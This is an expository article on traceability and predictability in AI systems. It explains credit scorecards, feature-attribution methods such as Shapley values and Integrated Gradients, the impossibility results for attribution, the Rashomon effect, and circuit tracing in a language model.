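# Feature Traceability and Predictability as Requirements for Transparent AI Systems

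## What do traceability and predictability mean for an AI system?

An AI system is traceable when, after it produces an output, someone can identify which features in its input or inside the model led to that output. It is predictable when someone can say in advance what it will do. Engineers, regulators and philosophers ask for both for the sake of transparency.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes an early and simple case for both traceability and predictability. It describes a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm isn't given anyone's race. Yet when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects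 the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree (a chain of simple questions), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who once lived in poor areas. The rejected applicant has a more basic complaint, that no bank will lend and "nobody knows why, and nobody can find out even in principle".

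Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second demand is that algorithms taking over social functions should be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this to *stare decisis*, the principle that binds judges to past precedent. They defend tying future decisions to past ones, even though better rules are always on the way, because people write contracts knowing how courts will enforce them. The law, they argue, exists less to optimise society than to "provide a predictable environment within which citizens can optimize their own lives". On this view, even a crude lending rule has some value if borrowers can plan around it. The analogy is imperfect because judges publish their reasons, which lawyers use to forecast the next ruling. Tracing a court's decision therefore helps people predict later ones, but whether the same is true of a machine is an open question.

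### Tracing through the model, tracing through the records

An input feature is a part of what the system receives, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt. An internal feature is an intermediate quantity that the model computes and that corresponds to something recognisable. Feature traceability is the ability to say which of these features contributed to an output and by how much, which is what a refused applicant needs to know.

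Official documents mostly use "traceability" in a different sense, to mean documenting how a system was built and what it decides. In 2019 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which split transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from a European research project, restates the guidelines' wording that developers should document the datasets, how the data were gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the system's decisions. The expert group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020, according to the European Commission. In the reference entry *Traceability*, Colantonio interprets the requirement as covering a model's whole life, from the origin of its data to the monitoring of its performance after release.

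Record traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from logs and documents, which data, model version and process led to an output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way and adds that records should also show who was responsible. Software engineers used the term before it was applied to AI. An international software engineering standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) defines traceability in terms of relationships between items, such as a requirement and the task that follows from it. Singh, Cobbe and Norval describe a wider version, decision provenance, which follows data across every connected system and organisation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender, takes up their argument that inspecting the model alone is not enough.

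Suppose the bank keeps perfect records. The file on a refusal holds the application as submitted, the model version, the training data and the name of the manager who approved the model. An investigator can rerun the case and get the same refusal, but still not know whether income, address or length of employment led to it. Under the 2019 guidelines, documentation should help reveal why a decision was wrong, and sometimes it does, for instance when the file shows that a dataset was mislabelled. The guidelines cover tracing the computation under a separate heading, explainability, which requires that people can understand and trace the system's decisions. Even a perfect feature trace would not replace the file, because it cannot show that a clerk mistyped the applicant's income. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) gives both senses of traceability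 in one footnote: documented track-keeping of processes, or following a data input through all its stages. If a requirement for "traceability" does not specify which sense it means, a log may be enough to satisfy it.

### Predictable to whom, and in what respect

Predictability is how well a stated observer, with stated information, can say in advance what a system will do or whether it will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as how well the best predictor in a given family can do within set limits on data, memory and computing power. Systems with the same average performance can differ in predictability. The paper gives the example of six self-driving systems that all average 62.5 percent. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can tell which trips to avoid. Another fails in a pattern that no simple function of bends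 and fog captures.

Observers also differ in what they have seen. A user has seen a few past outputs, a developer has the model and its test results, and an auditor may have the documents but little experience of the system in use. The observer can also be a program, such as an assessor, which is a separate model trained to predict whether a system will answer a given input correctly.

A prediction about an AI system can concern its exact output, the type of action it will take, or only whether it will succeed. Someone who commissions a marketing speech from a language model wants original wording, so predicting the text would defeat the purpose, but they would like to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its chess moves but had good reason to expect wins. Predictability does not imply success, since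 a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability for this reason.

A prediction about a system can fail because the observer lacks knowledge (epistemic unpredictability) or because the system behaves randomly (aleatory unpredictability). In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) give the example of a die, whose next roll a person can't foresee even if they know exactly how it works. They also built a fictional classifier that sorts coloured shapes into classes A and B. In one version, participants saw blue circles placed sometimes in A and sometimes in B, and saw no blue triangles at all. More examples would show them how the classifier sorts blue triangles. They would also learn how often blue circles fall into each class, but still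 couldn't be sure where the next one would go.

### The credit scorecard, where both are exact

Lenders have long used credit scorecards, which are fully traceable and predictable. To build one, an analyst sorts each item on a credit record into bands and gives each band a weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio between the band's frequency among people who defaulted and its frequency among people who did not. A logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted inputs to estimate the odds of default, then sets how much each item counts. Finally, the analyst rescales the result so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment, a procedure that *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) sets out. A customer's score is the sum of the points for the bands that apply, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*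 (2020) notes that it is easy to calculate by hand.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, published a complete example, using a public set of 10,459 home-equity credit records. Their card has 16 items and starts everyone at 385 points, and 20 points double the odds of repayment. Four of its entries show how a refusal breaks down:

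| Item on the record | Applicant's band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving credit in use | above 59.4% | −13 |
| Average age of accounts | up to 59.3 months | −13 |
| Time since last missed payment | up to 18.1 months | −8 |
| Accounts in good standing | 11 or fewer | −16 |

Together these lower the applicant's score by 50 points, or two and a half doublings of the odds, which divides the estimated odds of repayment by about 5.7. The applicant can predict the effect of a change just as exactly before reapplying. Revolving use of 26.3 percent or less earns 8 points, so paying down the balance that far will add 21 points if nothing else on the record changes.

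An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for an output among features. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Here the match is perfect because the model computes its output from the points themselves.

Even so, "the main reason" for a refusal depends on a comparison. Suppose an applicant has a recent missed payment (−8 points) and a middling external risk rating (−2). The missed payment counts for more when points are measured from zero. But the best bands for these items earn 3 and 14 points, so the applicant falls short of them by 11 and 16, and the rating becomes the main reason. Choosing a comparison is harder when a model lets items interact. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a serious recent delinquency and 53 percent revolving credit use.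 Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit contributed most when the same model compared the same record with passing applicants whose payment histories were more similar.

### What happens inside a neural network

Most of the systems that now raise these questions are neural networks, which have no table of points. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input, and the last layer's numbers are the output. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last layer gives every token in the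 vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For example, if there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88 and 12 percent. The system typically draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with examples and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the behaviour of an already trained model.

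As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. To trace an output through a network, researchers first have to find features inside it, but they use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a single neuron, a direction in a layer's activation space, an element of a dictionary of directions learned by a second network, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular task). Single neurons were the natural first candidate, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing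 them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

The picture of features as directions has a simple form, given in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026). A layer's activation on input $x$ is a weighted sum,

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. This looks a little like a scorecard. But the bank's analyst chose the sixteen items and can read their names, whereas here researchers have to discover the list, and later layers mix its entries in non-linear ways before any output appears.

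### How the two come apart

If a company logs every prompt, model version, logit and random draw of its language model, its engineers can reconstruct any past answer token by token. They still cannot predict tomorrow's answers, partly because the random draws have not happened yet, and partly because for most prompts the only practical way to learn the output is to run the model. Removing the randomness would not be enough to make the model predictable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that even "frozen" systems, which no longer learn, can be unpredictable. If the training data covers some kinds of input poorly, or the model fits its examples too closely to generalise well, an almost imperceptible change in the input can abruptly change the output. Some models also carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can get different answers at different times.

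A system can also be predictable without being traceable. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *Truthful AI*, where they note that a system could be truthful but opaque, or transparent and yet say many false things. For example, a network might have read handwritten postcodes almost without error for years. A postal clerk can predict its output by reading the envelope, although no engineer can say which pen strokes it relies on. But the clerk's confidence rests on the network's track record. If the network relies on some quirk of the local stationery, its accuracy will last only until the stationery changes. A feature trace might have revealed this dependence beforehand.

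Evans and colleagues also distinguish rationalising explanations, which give reasons to believe a statement, from process explanations, which describe how the system arrived at it. Only a process explanation would count as feature traceability, because a bank could give excellent reasons for refusing a loan that had no connection with how its model reached the refusal.

Whether traceability or predictability matters more depends on what someone can still do about the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and argues that the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. This argument is persuasive where harm is hard to undo, but it is much less useful to the refused applicant, who already has the decision and wants to contest it.

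### Locked and adaptive systems

So far the system has stayed the same between outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical software, calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use (quoted in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*). The scorecard meets both conditions. A language model with fixed weights and random sampling meets only the second. It is more useful to call a system "locked" if it stays fixed after release, whether or not its outputs involve chance.

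An adaptive system changes after release, through further training, updates or memory. *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* states that as the model learns, the same question will stop yielding the same results. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* counts a system as adaptive whether it learns continuously during use or is retrained periodically. Behavioural drift is a change in what a system does on the same inputs from one version or date to another.

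Drift makes both requirements harder to meet. A trace applies only to the version that produced the output, so the records have to identify that version. A user's past experience with the system also becomes a less reliable guide to its behavior as the system changes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that two systems of the same type would behave differently over time if exposed to different surroundings, so what an auditor learns from one copy may not hold for the other.

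## How is an output traced to the parts of its input?

A neural network has no table of points like a credit scorecard's, so attributing its output to input features requires calculating a score for each feature, usually by changing the input and observing the output. Most methods are based on gradients, removing one feature at a time, or Shapley values.

### Gradients, removal and Shapley values

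Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The gradient score of feature $j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that feature,

$$g_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Gradients are easy to compute because training a network already requires software that computes them. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used them to colour the pixels of an image by importance, producing the early "saliency maps". Raw gradients often look like noise, and much of the later work on saliency maps tried to smooth them.

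Removal measures a larger change. Its score is

$$r_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j}),$$

where $x_{\setminus j}$ is the same input with feature $j$ replaced by a baseline that represents its absence. The baseline might be an average income, a grey patch in a photograph, or a blank token in a prompt. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply this formula to a language model by replacing each input token in turn and measuring the change in the logit of an output token.

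Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide winnings among players who cooperate. To compute them for a model, start from the baseline and add the features one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature $j$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival:

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\}) - v(J)\bigr).$$

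Here $v(J)$ is the output when only the features in $J$ have their actual values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features are added before $j$. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, usually calculates $v(J)$ by averaging the model's output over typical values of the missing features. Even a model with 16 features has 65,536 subsets to evaluate, so software usually evaluates a sample of them or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

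### A worked example

Suppose a model with two features computes $f = 2a + b + 3ab$. The input is $a = b = 1$, and the baseline is 0 for both features. The output is 6. On their own, $a$ contributes 2 and $b$ contributes 1, and the remaining 3 appears only when both are present.

Removing $a$ leaves an output of 1, so $a$ scores 5. Removing $b$ leaves 2, so $b$ scores 4. The scores sum to 9, more than the full output of 6, because removing either feature also removes the shared 3, which is therefore counted twice. For the Shapley values, if $a$ is added first, it contributes 2 and $b$ then contributes 4. If $b$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $a$ then contributes 5. The averages are 3.5 for $a$ and 2.5 for $b$, which sum to 6.

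| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | 9 | How sensitive is the output to a slight change in this feature? |
| Removal | 5 | 4 | 9 | What would change if this feature were absent and the others stayed? |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | How should the features share the difference from the baseline? |

Gradients match removal here only because the output is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, and linear in $b$ when $a$ is fixed. Suppose a lender's model raises an applicant's score with income only up to £60,000. An applicant who earns £80,000 then has an income gradient of zero, even though replacing that income with zero would get the application rejected.

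Removal can also miss features that matter. If a model approves anyone who has either a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the decision. Both features therefore score 0, while Shapley values give each half the credit. Removal remains the right tool for someone who wants to know whether they would still have been refused if their postcode had been left out.

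A popular relative of these methods, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient for $a$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line is $2 + 3t$, which averages 3.5. The result for $b$ is 2.5, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in this case.

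### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, break faithfulness down into two conditions that researchers can check. The first is agreement: the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If an intervention changes the output by $\Delta$ and the scores imply a change of $\hat\Delta$, agreement requires

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

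for some stated tolerance $\xi$. The other condition is validity, which means that the intervention produces inputs that training has prepared the model to handle.

Whether scores meet the agreement condition depends on which interventions count. In the worked example, removing $a$ lowers the output by 5, which matches its removal score but not its Shapley value. Removing both features lowers the output by 6, which is the sum of the Shapley values, while the removal scores add up to 9. No pair of scores could match all the interventions, because the scores would have to be 5 and 4 and also add up to 6. When features interact, any list with one number per feature will be wrong about at least one intervention.

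Removing part of an input to measure its effect can give invalid results, a problem that is easy to overlook. A classifier's training photographs may not include any with a black rectangle in the middle, so its response to one may depend on how it extrapolates to unfamiliar images rather than on what the rectangle covers. The same problem occurs with tabular data. If an auditor sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves a large mortgage in place, the model must score an applicant unlike any in its training data.

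Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved that two models can agree on every real case and still get different SHAP values. The proof uses an extreme case in which two features are always equal and the models are simple step functions on a grid. The SHAP values can differ because SHAP also evaluates the models on mismatched pairs of values, which never occur in the data. One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs, so that inputs with blanks resemble its training data.

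### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests are the usual ways to check whether an attribution agrees with the model's behavior. In a deletion test, the researcher blanks out features in order of their scores, highest first, and records how the probability of the model's original answer falls. If the attribution is good, the probability should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring features and blanks out the rest. The probability should then stay high even when little of the input remains.

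For an image $x$ and an attribution map $M$, let $u_q$ and $l_q$ be the top and bottom fractions $q$ of pixels as ranked by $M$. Write $x \otimes S$ for the image with the pixels in $S$ blanked out, and $\phi$ for the probability of the original class. Averaging over a set $Q$ of fractions gives

$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(x \otimes l_q), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(x \otimes u_q).$$

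Nearly every step of either test uses a partly blank input, so both have the validity problem. The probability might drop sharply during deletion because the blanks disrupt the network, even if the deleted pixels hardly mattered. It might also stay high during insertion for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that this second failure can be severe. They built attribution maps by optimising the insertion score directly. On two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, these maps scored 0.73 and 0.85, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the best established method.

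To find out how the networks were getting the answers, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image) in a late layer. For each intact image, they repeatedly chose the channel whose removal weakened the prediction most, until the probability of the original class fell below half its starting value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The established methods they compared kept between 36 and 46 percent of their scores, while the optimised maps kept 79 percent on VGG16 and 82 percent on ResNet50. With the optimised maps, then, the networks were mostly reaching the right answer without the channels they had relied on most for the intact image. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method.

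Zhang and McMillan got equally damaging results from a simpler check. When they ran their optimisation on an all-black image, which contained no evidence for any category, various networks predicted the requested category in 92.8 to 100 percent of trials. They then changed the optimiser to reject any update that pushed the network's internal activations further from their values on the intact image. This cut the rate to 0.1 percent and still gave insertion scores of 0.51 and 0.59, slightly above those of the established methods.

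The channel test ranks methods but sets no threshold for calling one faithful, and a version for a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) failed to separate the optimised maps from two ordinary methods. A high insertion score alone is still weak evidence that an attribution describes the original computation, though blanks that look more like natural images might reduce this problem. The deletion test would have given some reason to suspect the optimised maps, which did worse on it than every other method on the same images.

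### Following a language model's own text

Tracing is harder for language models because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. A model solving an arithmetic problem may use the prompt to write an intermediate result, then use that result to write the answer. A method that measures only the prompt's direct influence on the answer will miss the sentences in the prompt that the model used to write the intermediate result.

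Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the text a model generates before its final answer. Their method, CAGE, applies any existing input-scoring method to each generated sentence, counting earlier generated sentences as inputs too. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose an intermediate sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from prompt sentence P and 0.2 from prompt sentence Q. The final answer gets 0.1 directly from P, 0.3 directly from Q and 0.6 from the intermediate sentence. Direct scoring makes Q look three times as important as P. CAGE adds the indirect influence, so P gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ and Q gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$. For a long answer, $A(I-A)^{-1}$ gives the total influence over every path, where $A$ is the matrix of direct influences.

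Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, using four small open models and five underlying scoring methods. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant prompt sentences whose score was within 50 percent of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. The largest improvement was from 0.196 to 0.458, so more than half of the relevant sentences still scored outside that range. The measure also assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally, which may not be true even if the problem requires all of them.

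CAGE also won all 80 main deletion comparisons, with average gains of 11 percent on two sets of fact-based tasks and 16 percent on the arithmetic problems. These tests replaced prompt sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, and a prompt with such tokens in the middle is unusual input for a language model. Setting negative scores to zero also removes from the explanation any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for following influence, not a representation of the model's internal computation.

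### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods, a large family that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if its scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of its scores for each function.

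The theorems assume that the user is asking how the model behaves near the case at hand, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise the output. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, to include functions that behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. The user answers yes or no based on the scores. In the worst case, no rule based on the scores can beat a coin toss, which has a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate that sum to 1.

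A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 1$. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1. But the output might have risen steadily from 0 to 1, so that raising $x$ further may raise it again, or it might have climbed to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and now be falling, so that raising $x$ will lower it. The score is the same for both functions, so it can't distinguish them. Linearity extends the problem to larger models, where such a function may be one term in a sum.

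Plain gradients aren't complete, but they give the correct answer to this question if the change is small enough, because the slope is positive for one function and negative for the other. For larger changes, their answer may be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking a narrower question and testing it directly. If an applicant wants to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would have changed the decision, the bank can run the model again with the higher income. Testing a whole range of changes takes many runs, which require very little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large language model. The altered inputs must still be valid. A wider problem is that many different explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by preferring minimal ones.

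The impossibility theorems are worst-case results, so SHAP may still work well for a particular model. Günther and colleagues studied when it does. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative for functions whose slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly.

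Even when a model simply adds up a separate deep tree for each feature, a SHAP explanation of one person's result reveals nothing about how the model treats anyone else. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, relative to its average, but a deep tree's output can change abruptly between one income and the next. A bank that publishes SHAP values would therefore also need to show that its model is simple or that the model's output changes smoothly around the case being explained. The reader may still learn little, because an explanation only has to rule out something with positive probability to count as informative.

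### Why equally accurate models disagree

Besides the model being explained, training could have produced many others with nearly the same accuracy, which is known as the Rashomon effect. These models may rely on different features. If two features carry overlapping information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, a model can use either and predict about equally well.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a short proof, which they checked by computer. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for the first model and the debt ratio first for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it allows no ties.

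When two features are correlated, their attribution scores can depend heavily on which one training happens to pick first. Caraker and colleagues analyse an idealised version of gradient boosting, a method that builds a model from many small decision trees. In this version, the feature picked first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the score of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8 that is about 2.8 times, even if the two features are equally useful. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. A lender that retrains its model with a new random seed could therefore give refused borrowers a different main reason for the refusal.

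Neural networks vary in the same way. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices of starting weights, data order, or which neurons to switch off temporarily during training. They compared pairs of similarly accurate networks that made the same prediction on the same input, and found that the networks' most important features often differed. On tabular data, the starting weights mattered most. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, but the experiment can't show why because the image networks also had a different design. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that different attributions don't prove that two networks compute their answers differently.

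Changing the type of model can also change which features are credited for an output. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that explanations credited different features in more than a third of cases, even though the models' predictions were identical. Matching predictions therefore don't guarantee matching explanations, a point that *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) attributes to earlier work by Brunet and colleagues.

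The common remedy is to train several models and average their attributions. Researchers were already doing this by 2021, when *Partial Order in Chaos* discussed it. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging over at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1 percent, but it means treating equally useful features as tied. Apicella and colleagues advise publishing the spread across models alongside any average, so that the average doesn't hide the disagreement.

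But the refusal came from only one model. If that model relied on income, a tie between income and the debt ratio misdescribes the refusal, even if the tie is stable. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs an attribution from the model that made it. The average may be the better guide to what to change before applying again, because the bank may have retrained its model by then.

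## How is an output traced to features inside the model?

Scores for input features can show that a word in a prompt mattered, but not how the model used it. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Deleting "Dallas" will probably change the answer, but that doesn't reveal whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data. The difference matters for predicting other answers, because a model that identifies the state first should also answer correctly for Houston, whereas one that relies on a memorised sentence about Dallas might not. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to find features inside the model and measure how they affect one another.

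### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Early researchers found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but also "polysemantic" neurons, which responded to unrelated things. One in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

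The leading explanation was superposition, in which features can outnumber neurons because their directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\phi_1 = (1, 0), \quad \phi_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \phi_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the layer's activation is $(1, 0)$. Measuring this activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, so a later layer that ignores negative values recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, and each feature appears at half its strength. If all three are likewise present, they cancel out and the activation is $(0, 0)$. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at once. It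 also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron's value depends on all three features.

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* when they observe it responding to more than one feature. Superposition is only one possible cause, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A layer of two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features.

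### Learning a larger set of features

If features do overlap, researchers can try to learn their directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the first network's activations. It converts an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from them as $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i \phi_i$. In its simplest form, training minimises

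$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder is a similar network that is trained to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. Because it can replace the layer, researchers can use it to calculate how one feature affects another.

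Extracted features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no transcoder feature that was active on all twelve. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases covered by a more specific feature. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles if those cities have their own features.

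### Circuit tracing step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method that uses transcoders to trace a single output of a language model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons and process the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders and leaves the attention layers unchanged.

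Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, which lengthens the chains that researchers have to read. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

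Next, the researchers build a replacement model by replacing the MLPs with the transcoder. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Since a 50 percent match is too low for tracing a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and fix the attention patterns (which positions draw information from which) at the values the original model computed. These changes guarantee that the local version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two reach that output in the same way.

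With attention fixed, each feature's effect on the next is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of the source, counting only direct paths. If one source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. If another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it contributes −0.6. If the target has no other sources, its input is 1.4, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. This is close to a credit scorecard for every feature in the model, except that the points hold for one prompt only.

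The resulting "attribution graph" can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They convert the edges into shares of influence and add up the influence along every path to the output, using the same matrix sum that CAGE applies to sentences. They then delete the nodes and edges with the least influence. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour than the full graph did. The researchers then group the remaining features with similar roles by hand.

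An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so each path in it is a hypothesis about the original model. In the last step, the researchers test each hypothesis by suppressing features in the original model and observing what changes.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital, and the two paths met at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. So the model seems to have used Texas as an intermediate step while also using a memorised association.

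The researchers fixed their labels and clusters before running any tests. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to switch to California's capital.

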